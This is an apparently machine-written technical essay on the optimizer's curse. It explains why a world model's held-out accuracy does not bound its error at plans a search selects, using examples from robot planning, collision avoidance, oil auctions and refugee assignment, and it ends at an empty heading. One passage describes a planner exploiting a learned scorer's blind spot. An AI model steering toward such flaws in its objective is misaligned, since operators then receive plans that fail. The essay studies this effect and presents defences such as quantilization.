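# Why a world model's average accuracy does not bound its error on the choices an optimizer makes

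## What a world model is, and what its accuracy score measures

A world model is a description of some part of the world that predicts what follows from an action. Engineers write some world models by hand, as equations or tables of probabilities, and fit others to recorded data. To choose an action, an optimizer (or search) runs many candidates through the model and returns the one whose predicted result scores best. Developers usually report an accuracy score to show that a model is reliable. This score is the average error of the model's predictions on cases they didn't use to fit it. That average is weak evidence of how large the model's error is on the one action the optimizer returns.

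Suppose a search compares 100 plans that are all worth the same. The model scores 99 of them correctly and overrates the other by 10 points, so its mean error is 0.1. Because the search picks the plan with the highest score, it always returns the overrated one, and the error on the chosen plan is 10. With a million plans and still only one overrated, the mean error falls to 0.00001, but the error on the chosen plan is still 10.

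### A hand-built model and a learned one

The first world models were built by hand. In 1971 Fikes and Nilsson encoded actions as operators with preconditions and effects, and planned by searching through the changes those operators allow; by 1990 Schmidhuber was using recurrent neural networks to learn the model instead, as *Business World Model* (2026) recounts. Both kinds are still used.

ACAS X, the designated successor to the rule-based collision alarm (TCAS) that large aircraft now carry, uses a hand-built model. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. In the version that gives vertical advice, a state consists of the relative altitude of the two aircraft, their vertical rates, the previous advisory and the time left until they lose horizontal separation. The model assumes that the other aircraft accelerates at random, following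 a normal distribution with mean zero, and that the pilot reacts after a random delay. The designers assign a large penalty to a collision and smaller penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. A computer then works backwards from the moment of collision to fill a table with the expected total reward for every possible advisory in every state. In flight, the system looks up the present state in the table, averages over nearby states because its sensors are imprecise, and issues the advisory with the best value.

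RoboJEPA (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) is a learned model for robots. It has up to 8 billion parameters and was trained on 23 datasets from twelve robot platforms. An image encoder turns each camera frame into a long list of numbers, called features. The network predicts the next frame's features from the features so far, the robot's position and an action, and it predicts several steps ahead by taking its own predictions as input. To plan a task, the user supplies a picture of the finished result, and a search procedure called the cross-entropy method looks for actions that lead to it. The search draws a batch of random action sequences, scores each by how close its predicted end is to the goal picture, draws the next batch around the best ones, and repeats. RoboJEPA builds on the recipe of *V-JEPA 2* (2025), in which the robot carries out only the first action of the winning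 sequence before it plans again.

In both systems the model and the search are separate parts. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) calls the model descriptive and the planner normative, and warns that treating them as one hides whether a failure came from wrong dynamics or from a wrong objective or search. A convincing prediction also doesn't prove that the model is good. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that a video generator can produce plausible footage and still fail to predict what the robot's own actions will do.

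### True value, score and error

Some notation keeps the parts distinct. Let V(a) be the true value of action a, what it is really worth. Let U(a) be the model score, what the model predicts it to be worth. The error X(a) is the difference, so that

U(a) = V(a) + X(a).

The chosen action a* is the one with the highest U among those the search considered. An action can have a high U because V is high or because the error X is high, and the search has access only to their sum. The more actions it considers, the more chances it has to find one whose error is large and positive.

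Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the two parts separately. They took a published world model and a simulated task called Wall, in which an agent must pass through a door between two rooms, and ran the cross-entropy method for 30 rounds on each of 148 problems. After every round they executed the current plan in the simulator. The predicted cost kept falling, so U kept rising. But the share of plans that reached the goal peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds and dropped to 0.39 after 30, and a run of 60 rounds ended at 0.28. Most of the increase in U in the later rounds was therefore error. The size of the effect varied across the thirteen combinations of model, task and search they tested. Seven ended up failing between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved in earlier rounds, while the other six lost at most 8%.

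### What a held-out test estimates

The test distribution D covers the cases used to measure the model's accuracy, and the selected distribution Q covers the cases that the search's choices lead to. In the example with 100 plans, D weights every plan equally, while Q puts all its weight on the faulty one. The three measures of error below are easy to confuse.

| Quantity | In the 100-plan example | How to find it |
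|---|---|---|
| Average error under D | 0.1 | Test on held-out cases |
| Average error under Q | 10 | Carry out the chosen plans and compare the results with their scores |
| Worst-case error over all actions | 10 | Prove a bound, or check every action |

The worst-case error and the error under Q are equal here only because the example is so simple. If the model also underrated one plan by 50, the worst-case error would be 50, but the error under Q would still be 10, because a search never returns a plan that the model underrates so badly. A worst-case bound is therefore safe to rely on, but it is often much larger than the error under Q.

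A held-out test estimates only the average under D. For RoboJEPA, Zholus and colleagues report the mean prediction error over nine steps, in scenes absent from the training data, under the recorded action sequences. Prediction error is a sensible thing to measure. If V is how close the robot really comes to the goal picture, measured in the same features that the search uses, then by the triangle inequality the error in an action sequence's final score is at most the error in its predicted final features. But the recordings contain actions that a person or an earlier controller had some reason to take, and the test does not measure the error on the other actions that the search proposes.

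Even when D covers the search's candidates, a sample can miss the faulty one. A tester who draws 20 of the 100 plans at random will miss the faulty plan four times out of five, and will then report no errors.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial on learning to act from fixed data, gives two reasons why D and Q differ. A new policy (a rule for choosing actions) takes the system into states that the old one seldom visited. Maximizing shifts the distribution further, because it selects the inputs with the highest estimates.

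A model's accuracy on labelled data can be a poor guide, in either direction, to its accuracy on the candidates that a search proposes. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) reports robot experiments that show this. The learned component was a scorer of outcomes, trained on comparisons between pairs of clips. In most of the experiments, the search used the true simulator for the dynamics, so any errors came from the scorer. One scorer, for a robot arm that opens a drawer, picked the better clip in 88% of held-out pairs, but its scores had almost no correlation (0.07) with the true returns on the search's candidates. A scorer for a hopping robot showed the opposite pattern, with a step-by-step correlation of only 0.08 on its labelled data but a correlation of 0.66 on the search's candidates.

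Across RoboJEPA models of different sizes, however, lower held-out error went with better planning, strongly enough that Zholus and colleagues recommend using held-out error in place of trials on real robots. The link was weak on one task, where the arm had to reach around an obstacle. On that task, a model with 300 million parameters beat one with a billion until the team trained the models on longer predictions. The accuracy score seems to be a fair guide for ranking models that share a design and a training recipe, but it does not give the size of a model's error on the plan it selects.

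### Overestimate and loss

A large error at the chosen action can do two kinds of harm, and one can occur without the other. The overestimate is the expected amount by which the chosen action's score exceeds its true value, E[U(a*) − V(a*)]. The loss is the true value of the best available action minus the true value of the chosen one.

In the example, the overestimate is 10 and the loss is zero, because all 100 plans are worth the same. Anyone who budgeted on the score would get 10 less than expected, but no other plan would have been better. If the overrated plan were worth 5 less than the others, its score would still be the highest by 5, so the search would still choose it. The overestimate would still be 10, but the loss would be 5. Loss can also occur without an overestimate. If one plan is worth 5 more than the rest and the model underrates it by 6, the search chooses one of the others.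 That plan's score is exactly right, but the loss is 5.

One line of algebra connects the two. Call the truly best action b. The search preferred a*, so U(a*) ≥ U(b), and therefore

V(b) − V(a*) ≤ X(a*) − X(b).

The loss is at most the difference between the error at the chosen action and the error at the best one. An error common to all actions cancels. Bakshi and Bose observe the same thing in their planner, where a mistake shared by all candidates changes none of the weights the planner gives them. The quality of the choice depends on whether the model ranks actions in the right order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) bases its definition of safety on this ordering, and calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality.

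Published measurements show both kinds of harm. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared the return that a model predicted for each executed plan with the return that followed. Every planner's predicted return was too high by about 2, with a range of 2.05 to 2.19 for ten-step plans. Because this overestimate was nearly the same for every planner, it gives no reason to prefer one to another. On Wall, by contrast, Tian and colleagues found a loss. The search had solved 122 of the 148 problems at some round, but its final plan failed on 64 of those 122. Wherever the successful and failing plans could be compared, the failing one had the better score.

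Overestimates and loss need different remedies. If the model overestimates every return by the same amount, say 2, subtracting 2 from each prediction fixes the error without changing the choice. This correction matters when someone compares the predicted return with an outside standard, such as a budget, a safety limit or the option of doing nothing, because the shared error does not cancel there. Subtracting a constant does not reduce loss, because the ranking stays the same. Changing the ranking requires a better model in the region being searched, a more restrained search, or real trials of the leading candidates.

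### Where the errors come from

The errors that a search can select for have three main sources.

A score estimated from a limited sample, such as the average of a few dozen simulated runs, contains random noise. Even if each score is right on average, the highest of many will tend to be too high, a result known as the optimizer's curse.

Repeating a measurement does not reduce systematic error. One source of this error is misspecification, where no setting of the model's parameters matches reality. TCAS, for example, predicts the result of each possible advisory by assuming that the pilot responds after five seconds and then accelerates steadily. In the 2002 collision over Überlingen, the pilots of one aircraft followed air traffic control instead of their advisory, and Katz and colleagues list the system's dependence on such fixed assumptions as one of the factors. Regularization, which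 penalizes complicated fits to keep a model from fitting noise, can also produce systematic error by smoothing away real sharp features. Faulty training data can produce it too. On Wall, the stored positions moved only half as far per action as the pictures showed. The model learned both rates with a normal validation loss, and the search exploited the contradiction by choosing oversized actions. Further training on the same labels barely helped, giving a success rate of 0.42 on 50 problems, whereas training on corrected labels raised it to 0.84.

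The remaining source of error is thin data. Levine and colleagues stress that ordinary fitting gives no guarantee about the error where the training set has few or no examples. A search can still select options there. In one of Bakshi and Bose's recorded episodes, the robot arm didn't touch the drawer and instead parked in a corner of the workspace that appeared nowhere in the data but that the scorer rated highly.

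### Questions for judging a plan

Anyone who has to decide how far to trust a plan that came out of a world model will want answers to the following:

1. How many candidates did the search compare, how noisy were their scores, and how large an overestimate would noise alone produce?
2. How much error at the chosen action does the reported accuracy leave room for?
3. Do extreme errors die out quickly, or are the tails heavy enough for a few of them to dominate the choice?
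4. How many steps does the plan have, and how does the error grow from one step to the next?
5. How small a change to an ordinary input is enough to produce a large error?
6. Can a statistical correction pull the scores back toward plausible values, and what does it take for granted?
7. Did the developers train the model to be accurate where the search will look?
8. Has anybody measured the error on the choices that the search selects?
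9. If a check declared the plan safe, did it test the plan against the world or against a model?

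## Estimating the overestimate when errors are random noise

Random noise is the easiest of these errors to calculate with. Its effect on choices became well known through oil lease auctions. Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, described it in 1971 and called it the winner's curse.

### The winner's curse in auctions

Thaler (1988) explains the argument in *The Winner's Curse*. Several companies bid for the right to drill on one tract, and the oil under it is worth the same to whichever company wins (economists call this a common-value auction). Each company's experts estimate that value. Some estimates are too high and others too low, but on average they are right. A company with a high estimate tends to bid more, so the winner tends to be the company whose experts overestimated most. It may lose money or make a smaller profit than it expected.

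The more bidders there are, the larger the winner's error is likely to be. Suppose the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $20 million, and every company bids its own estimate minus the same discount. The company with the highest estimate then wins. With three bidders, the highest estimate is on average $17 million too high, so the companies need a discount of $17 million just to break even. With ten bidders, they need a discount of $31 million. A company should therefore bid lower the more rivals it has, even though a low bid is then less likely to win. Capen and his colleagues asked how a bidder should feel after winning against 50 others, and answered "Ill." In this example, that winner's estimate is about $45 million too high on average.

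People find this hard to do. In one experiment that Thaler reviews, business students bid for jars that were each worth $8. Their average estimate was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. In another, by Kagel and Levin, small groups of bidders earned about 65% of the profit that theory predicts for rational bidders. In groups of six or seven, people bid more aggressively, although they should have bid less, and lost $0.88 per auction instead of making the predicted profit of $4.68.

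It is less clear that oil companies made the same mistake. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen calculated that 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico, issued between 1954 and 1969, lost an average of $192,128 each. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau made different assumptions about oil prices and discount rates and found that the companies made a profit, although 12 of the 18 bidders they studied would have earned more by bidding lower. Porter and other co-authors later concluded that bidders for the offshore leases of 1954 to 1970 knew about the winner's curse and mostly allowed for it. Capen told AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, that Atlantic Richfield's strategy was to bid about 30% of its own estimate, depending on competition and uncertainty. The studies differ on how well companies adjusted their bids, but the need to adjust follows from the statistics alone.

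### The same effect without rivals

Capen and his colleagues thought competition caused the problem. Randall (1990), in *How to Estimate Worth of Minor Value Oil, Gas Producing Properties*, quotes their view that a company can offset the properties it overvalues with those it undervalues only if it has no competition. A company without competition can do this if it buys every property it examines, but if it examines many and buys only the most promising, it will still tend to pick overestimates.

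Brown made this point about investment projects in 1974. A firm that selects a few projects from many will tend to earn less revenue than it projected, even if its projections are right on average across all the projects it considered. Harrison and March (1984) called the gap between the expected and the actual result postdecision surprise, and showed that it arises in any decision with many alternatives or great uncertainty. Thaler, who summarizes both papers, gives the example of a university department hiring a new colleague. Interviewing more candidates gets the department a better colleague, but also makes that colleague more likely to fall short of its expectations.

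Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its present name and a general proof. They assume that every score is unbiased before selection. For any action picked in advance, in other words, the score is right on average: E[U(a)] = V(a). Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short version of the proof. Let b be the truly best action. The chosen action a* has the top score, so U(a*) ≥ U(b). Since b is truly best, V(b) ≥ V(a*). Together these give

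U(a*) − V(a*) ≥ U(b) − V(b).

The right-hand side is the error in the score of b. The true values alone determine which action is b, so selection by score does not affect this error, and it averages zero. The overestimate, which is the average of the left-hand side, is therefore at least zero, and it is above zero whenever some other action has a chance of outscoring b. The proof does not assume that the errors are normal or independent.

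Keeping track of the two gaps in the proof gives a more useful result:

overestimate = E[U(a*) − U(b)] + E[V(b) − V(a*)].

The last term is the expected loss, and the term before it cannot be negative. So when the scores are unbiased, the overestimate is at least as large as the expected loss, and any upper limit on the overestimate also applies to the expected loss. An upper limit on the expected loss does not limit the overestimate in the same way, because if all the options are equally good, the expected loss is zero but the overestimate is not. A model can cause an expected loss without an overestimate only if its scores are biased, as in the earlier example of a plan that the model underrates by 6.

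### How large the overestimate is

The calculation is simplest when all N actions have the same true value and their errors are independent draws from one distribution. The top score is below x only if all N scores are, so if each score is below x with probability F(x), the top score is below x with probability F(x)^N. With ten actions and errors symmetric around zero, the top score is too low only if all ten errors are negative, which happens less than one time in a thousand.

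The mean of this distribution is the overestimate. The table gives it for normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. Smith and Winkler report the values for up to ten options, and the same formula gives the rest.

| Number of options N | Overestimate | √(2 ln N) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 |

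For noise with standard deviation σ, the overestimate is σ times what it would be for noise with standard deviation 1. If the noise in each plan's score has a standard deviation of 4 points and the search compares 1,000 plans of equal value, the winning score will be about 13 points too high.

The last column is a common approximation. It is always somewhat too high, because it is really an upper limit. For any positive number t, the exponential of t times the largest error is at most the sum of the exponentials of t times each error. For normal errors, each term of that sum has mean exp(t²σ²/2). The exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials, so

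exp(t · E[largest error]) ≤ N · exp(t²σ²/2).

Taking logarithms gives E[largest error] ≤ (ln N)/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln N)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln N). This bound holds even if the errors are not independent. It also holds if the plans have different true values, because the error at the chosen plan cannot exceed the largest error. Someone who knows only the number of plans and the size of the noise can therefore use σ√(2 ln N) as a cautious estimate.

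The overestimate grows slowly with N. Comparing a million plans instead of 1,000 increases it by half, from 3.24 to 4.86 standard deviations. Reducing the noise has a larger effect, because the overestimate is proportional to σ, and averaging k simulated runs divides σ by √k. Suppose a team can do 10,000 runs, and a single run's result has a standard deviation of 1. The overestimate is 1.02 if the team simulates 1,000 plans ten times each and 0.25 if it simulates 100 plans 100 times each, though the smaller search may miss a better plan.

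A stronger search also finds better plans, as long as the noise is equally large for all of them. Suppose the plans' true values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, and let m be the entry in the table's middle column. On average, the chosen plan's true value is then mτ²/√(τ² + σ²) above a typical plan's, and its overestimate is mσ²/√(τ² + σ²). Both are proportional to m, so their ratio stays the same. If τ equals σ, on average half of the winning score's lead over a typical plan reflects higher true value, whether the search compared ten plans or a million. Noise of this kind doesn't explain why the plans for Wall, the two-room task, got worse when Tian and colleagues ran the search longer.

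The overestimate also does not average out over many decisions. *The optimizer's curse*, a 2026 post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, considers a decision tree in which chance determines the situation and the decision maker then picks the better-looking of two options. If the two options are always equally good, the estimate for each situation is 0.56 standard deviations too high on average. The estimated value of the whole tree is too high by the same amount, however many situations it contains.

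### Differences between the true values

The overestimate is smaller when the true values differ, because the truly best option is then more likely to have the top score, and its score is unbiased. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with three options whose true values are −Δ, 0 and Δ, and whose scores have a standard deviation of 1. A fault in their simulation made most of the overestimates they published in 2006 too low, and their *Correction* (2007) replaced them.

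| Gap Δ | Overestimate, corrected | Overestimate as printed in 2006 | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.98 |

The old figures were wrong, because the overestimate cannot be smaller than the expected loss. At a gap of 1, the decision maker picks a worse option 27% of the time and loses at least 1 each time, so the expected loss is at least 0.27. The 2006 paper gave an overestimate of 0.22. The old figures still circulate (Ben-Haim's notes reproduce them), so it is worth checking which version a source uses.

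With the corrected figures, a gap as large as the noise reduces the overestimate by only about a third. The reduction may be smaller in a search over thousands of plans, because many plans are likely to be nearly as good as the best one.

### Unequal noise

A model's scores are often noisier for some plans than for others. Plans with noisier scores are more likely to rank first, so the overestimate depends more on the noise of the plans that tend to win than on the average noise. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for 900 of them and 3 for the other 100. The best score among the 900 will be about 3.2 too high. The best among the 100 will be about 7.5 too high (3 × 2.51), so one of the noisy plans almost always wins. Someone who pooled all the plans would calculate a standard deviation of 1.34 and expect an overestimate of only 4.3.

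When noise is unequal, searching more plans can also lead to a worse choice. Suppose each noisy plan is really worth 2 less than the others. If one of ten plans is noisy, the optimizer picks it about one time in eight, so the average loss is about 0.25. If 100 of 1,000 plans are noisy, the optimizer nearly always picks a noisy one, and the average loss is close to 2.

### Errors that the options share

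Scores from one model usually share some errors. Smith and Winkler give the example of a company comparing ways to develop an oil field. The scores all depend on one estimate of the amount of oil in the ground, so if that estimate is too high, every score is too high.

They show the effect of shared errors with two equally good options, each scored too high or too low by the same fixed amount with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high 75% of the time, so the chosen score is too high on average. If the errors always agree, the chosen score is too high only half the time and is right on average.

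For normal errors with the same correlation ρ between every pair, each error splits into a shared part and a separate part:

X(a) = σ√ρ · Z + σ√(1 − ρ) · ε(a).

Z is the same for all options, the ε(a) are independent, and each of these variables has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because Z adds the same amount to every score, it doesn't affect which option scores highest. The selection effect comes only from the separate parts of the errors, whose standard deviation is σ√(1 − ρ), so it is √(1 − ρ) times its value for independent errors. With 1,000 equally good options and a correlation of 0.9, it falls from 3.24σ to 1.02σ.

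However, the shared part stays in the winning score. It averages to zero only over many separate estimates of the oil in the ground, and a company that has made one estimate has the same value of Z in all its scores. If the shared error instead has a nonzero mean β, the overestimate is β plus the selection effect, and comparing more plans does not reduce β.

Correlation also reduces the effective number of options. The cross-entropy method draws each new batch of plans around the best earlier ones, so many candidates are close copies with nearly the same error. If 1,000 equally good plans fall into ten families, and all the plans in a family have the same error, the overestimate is 1.54σ, the same as for a search over ten plans.

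### Errors that do not average to zero

Apart from the shared bias β, these results assume that the error at each option would average to zero if someone estimated its value many times. This assumption is reasonable for scores that come from a limited number of simulated runs. A team can measure σ by scoring one plan repeatedly with fresh random numbers. It can also remove the selection effect by rescoring the winning plan with new runs. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with a prior estimate.

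Rerunning a model neither corrects nor reveals its systematic errors. If a network always gives the same output for the same input, its measured σ is zero however much it overrates a plan, so the noise formula gives an overestimate of zero. Counting only the plans scored is also misleading, because a search that uses its early scores to decide where to look next can move step by step toward a large fixed error. N would have to include every plan the search could have reached. For systematic errors, developers usually have only the average error from a held-out test.

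## Working out how much error an accuracy score allows at the chosen action

The average error on a held-out test limits the error under the selected distribution Q if Q does not differ too much from the test distribution D.

### Two limits on the error under Q

Suppose Q gives no case more than w times its probability under D. Then

E_Q|X| = Σ Q(a)|X(a)| ≤ w · Σ D(a)|X(a)| = w · E_D|X|,

so the mean absolute error grows at most w-fold. In the example with 100 plans, the test gives each plan a probability of 1/100 and the search always returns the faulty one, so w is 100. The mean error under D is 0.1, and the limit is 100 × 0.1 = 10, which is exactly the error on the chosen plan. With a million plans, the mean error is 10,000 times smaller, but w is 10,000 times larger.

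Developers often report the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. The matching measure of the distance between Q and D is the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(Q, D) = Σ Q(a)²/D(a) − 1.

It is zero when Q equals D, and it grows quickly when Q favours cases that are rare under D. The mean error under Q is the average, under D, of the product of Q(a)/D(a) and |X(a)|. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares, so

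E_Q|X| ≤ √(1 + χ²(Q, D)) · RMSE under D.

With 100 plans, 1 + χ² is 100 and the RMSE is 1, so the limit is again 10.

Either limit can be the lower one. Suppose the search picks at random among ten of the 100 plans, so that w and 1 + χ² are both 10. If one of the ten is the faulty plan, their true mean error is 1. The w-fold limit is also 1, but the chi-squared limit is 3.2. If all 100 plans instead have an error of 1, the w-fold limit is 10 and the chi-squared limit is still 3.2.

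The same inequality, applied to the error's deviation from its mean, limits the overestimate directly:

E_Q[X] ≤ E_D[X] + √χ²(Q, D) · (standard deviation of X under D).

### How far a search moves Q away from D

If a search draws N candidates from D and returns the one with the best score, w is at most N. The returned plan is one of the N draws, and the chance that at least one of them is plan a is at most N · D(a). If no two scores tie, the chi-squared divergence χ² satisfies 1 + χ² = N²/(2N − 1), which is about N/2.

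| Candidates N | Largest possible w | √(1 + χ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 22 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 707 |

For 1,000 equally good plans whose scores have normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, the overestimate is 3.24, far below the limit of 22. The limit is higher because it holds for any distribution of errors, including one with a few enormous errors. Knowing how the tails of the distribution behave can lower the limit.

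The table does not apply to a search that works in rounds, such as the cross-entropy method. If each round drew only from the best tenth of the previous round's distribution, w could grow tenfold per round and reach 10³⁰ after 30 rounds. The cross-entropy method also fits a new bell curve to the best plans in each round, and that curve can cover plans that D almost never produces.

A search can also keep w small by design. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) introduces Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which returns a random action from the top fraction q of D, ranked by score, so w and 1 + χ² are both 1/q. If the score leaves out some kind of harm, the average harm from a random pick in the top 10% is at most ten times the average under D, and from the top 1% at most 100 times. This is useful only if the average harm under D is low. Carey's *when to use quantilization*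 (2019) defends that assumption for cases where D comes from a human teacher. The teacher may forget to penalize some failures, but should not overlook mistakes they often make.

These limits use the true average error under D, which a test can only estimate. If 3,000 random test cases contain no faulty prediction, the tester can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about one in 1,000. At that rate, a search that compares 1,000 candidates from D has a 63% chance of including at least one whose prediction is faulty. The search will return that candidate if the fault makes the model overrate it by enough.

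### A single action in a continuous space

Many actions are continuous quantities, such as a dose or a motor torque. If D spreads its probability smoothly over them, each action has probability zero under D. A search that returns a single action then makes both w and χ² infinite, so the limits no longer restrict the error.

No proof can bound the error at the chosen action from the mean error alone. Suppose the action a is a number between 0 and 1, D is uniform, and the model is exact except on an interval of width 0.000001, where it overrates every action by 1,000. Its mean error is 0.001. If the interval were a thousand times narrower and the error there a thousand times larger, the mean error would still be 0.001.

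Knowing how sharply the error can change would help limit the error at the chosen action. Suppose the error changes by at most L per unit of a. If the error is M at one action, nearby errors must also be large, so the area under the error graph includes at least a triangle of height M and base M/L. If this triangle fits in the interval, the mean error is at least its area, M²/(2L), so M is at most √(2L × mean error). This bound on M becomes much weaker when an action consists of many numbers. Halving the bound takes a fourfold reduction in the mean error when an action is one number, but a thousandfold reduction when it is nine.

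### A straight line fitted to a peak

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives a simple example of an accurate model that fails at the chosen action. The action is a number t between 0 and 1, such as a dose. The true outcome rises linearly from zero at t = 0 to y_max at t0 = 1 − e, where e is small, then falls linearly to zero at t = 1. The analyst has unlimited noiseless data, spread uniformly over t, and fits a straight line through the origin.

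The least-squares slope is the average of t times the outcome, divided by the average of t²:

slope = [(1 + t0) · y_max/6] / (1/3) = (1 + t0) · y_max/2.

The mean-squared error of this line is e(4 − e) · y_max²/12. With e = 0.01 and y_max = 1, the slope is 0.995 and the mean-squared error is about 0.0033, so the line explains 96% of the variance in the outcomes. Because the line always rises, the search picks t = 1, where the model predicts 0.995 and the true outcome is 0, an overestimate of 0.995. The best choice, t = 0.99, has a true outcome of 1, so the loss is 1.

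Making e smaller improves the accuracy score but not the choice. With e = 0.0001, the mean-squared error falls to 0.000033, but the search still picks t = 1 and the overestimate rises to 0.99995.

The model is misspecified because no straight line through the origin matches the peak, but its large errors occur only in a narrow strip that contributes little to the average. The steepness limit holds in this example but is too high to be useful. For e = 0.01, the error changes by at most about 101 per unit and has a mean absolute value of 0.0123, which together allow an error of up to 1.58.

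A quantilizer that picks at random from the top tenth of scores would do much better here. Its pick is a random t between 0.9 and 1, and the true outcome averages 0.91. The mean absolute error over that range is 0.06, which is within the w-fold limit of 0.12 and the chi-squared limit of 0.18.

Bastani and colleagues concede that such a sudden drop is unlikely with a single variable, but they argue that real problems have many variables, which leave far more room for small regions where a model is wrong.

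### A model that could have been right

A more flexible model avoids misspecification, but it usually needs regularization, which Bastani and colleagues show can cause the same problem even when the model family contains the true model.

In their example, an agency sends each refugee to location A (t = 0) or location B (t = 1). Each person has one measured trait x, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The true outcome is bx plus noise, wherever the person goes, so no assignment rule can change the average outcome, which is zero. The analyst fits

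outcome = c₁t + c₂x + c₃tx.

The right answer is c₂ = b, with the other two coefficients zero. In the historical data, a random procedure sent a share p of the refugees to B, with p close to 1. Since tx equals x for everyone at B, the two features are nearly identical in this data. The data therefore determine the sum c₂ + c₃ accurately but contain little information about how it divides between the two coefficients.

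The analyst uses ridge regression, which minimizes the average squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. Putting the whole effect on c₂ adds a penalty of λb², while splitting it equally adds only λb²/2. If λ is much larger than the share of records from A, ridge regression splits the effect almost equally.

The model then correctly predicts bx at B but predicts bx/2 at A. For b = 1 and a person with x = −2, the true average outcome is −2 in both places, but the model predicts −2 at B and −1 at A. The optimizer therefore sends everyone with a negative x to A and everyone else to B. The predicted average outcome is b/(2√(2π)), about 0.20b, but the true average is still zero.

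With so much data that sampling noise is negligible, the coefficient is

c₃ = bλp / [p(1 − p) + λ(1 + p) + λ²],

and the overestimate is c₃/√(2π). The table gives some results for b = 1. The last column is √(1 + χ²) times the RMSE.

| Share of records from A | Penalty λ | Mean-squared error under D | Overestimate | Chi-squared limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.0045 | 0.180 | 0.48 |
| 0.1% | 0.032 | 0.00048 | 0.193 | 0.49 |
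| 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.197 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.0011 | 0.132 | 0.24 |
| 1% | 0.001 | 0.00007 | 0.033 | 0.06 |

From the first row to the third, the test error falls about ninetyfold while the overestimate rises slightly. The rows follow the proof by Bastani and colleagues, which divides the share of records from A by ten and λ by about three each time the number of records n grows a hundredfold. The test error approaches zero because it gives location A little weight and because a smaller λ makes the predictions at B more accurate. The equal split persists because the total weight of the penalty grows as n^(3/4), faster than the number of records from A, which grows as √n.

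Bastani and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the overestimate is at least b/(3√(2π)), about 0.13b, minus a remainder that shrinks to zero as n grows. With b = 1 and 95% confidence, this conservative bound becomes positive only at nearly 300 million records, but the formula for c₃ shows that the overestimate does not require a sample that large.

The chi-squared limit stays near 0.5 in the first three rows because the divergence between the new assignments and the old ones grows as fast as the test error shrinks. The third and fifth rows have almost the same test error, but one overestimate is six times the other. The divergence accounts for this difference, which the accuracy score alone would not show.

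### Why the usual checks don't help

Analysts often defend a predicted gain by pointing to other checks on the model or the data. Bastani and colleagues collected four such defences from published papers and showed that none rules out an overestimate of the gain.

A model is calibrated if, across all the cases where it predicts a given value, the outcomes average that value. This average is also taken under D. In the refugee example, almost all of those cases come from B, where the model is right, so the errors at A would barely affect the result of a calibration test.

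A model is stable if it changes little when the analyst fits it to new or resampled data. A stable model has little random noise, but it may still be biased. In the straight-line example, the data are unlimited, so every resample gives the same slope and the same wrong choice.

Both examples assume that actions were assigned at random, so no hidden factor influenced who received which action. Random assignment can still make some actions very rare, as when it assigns 1% of people to A, and it does not correct a model with the wrong functional form.

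With sample splitting, the analyst fits one model to choose the policy and another, on separate data, to evaluate it. This counters the optimizer's curse because the noise in the second model is independent of the choice. The remaining error is the second model's systematic error, averaged over the actions the new policy selects. In the refugee example, the second model also splits the effect equally, so its estimate includes the same false gain of 0.20b.

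### When the overestimate disappears

Each example depends on a particular flaw, and the problem disappears without it. If the analyst in the peak example used a model family that included peaks, the unlimited data would identify the right one. In the refugee example, the last two rows of the table keep the share from A at 1% and lower the penalty λ. The overestimate shrinks with λ and vanishes in the limit. Bastani and colleagues accept that, in general, the effect disappears as the data grow if the model is well specified. It persists in their proof only because location A becomes rarer in each larger data set. No single agency's records would follow that sequence, but the proof shows that no accuracy threshold, however strict, guarantees a small overestimate.

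The analyst could also drop the penalty. Ordinary least squares is unbiased in this example, so with sample splitting the predicted gain would be right on average, but the estimates would vary more. With 10,000 records, 100 of them from A, and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the estimate of c₃ would have a standard deviation of about 0.1.

In some problems, the data cover every possible decision from the start. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) studies decisions whose cost is a known function of the decision and of a random quantity that the decision doesn't affect. For example, an investor with records of past returns can calculate what any portfolio would have earned, even one that nobody held. The optimizer still picks a decision that suits the sample too well, but the resulting bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of samples, and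 the paper derives a formula to estimate and subtract it. In a test with 40 assets and 100 samples, the corrected estimates were close enough to the truth to identify the best setting of the optimizer, while the uncorrected average made the portfolios look better than they were. A world model is usually needed when the action does change what happens and each record contains the result of only one action.

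### A limit based on correlation

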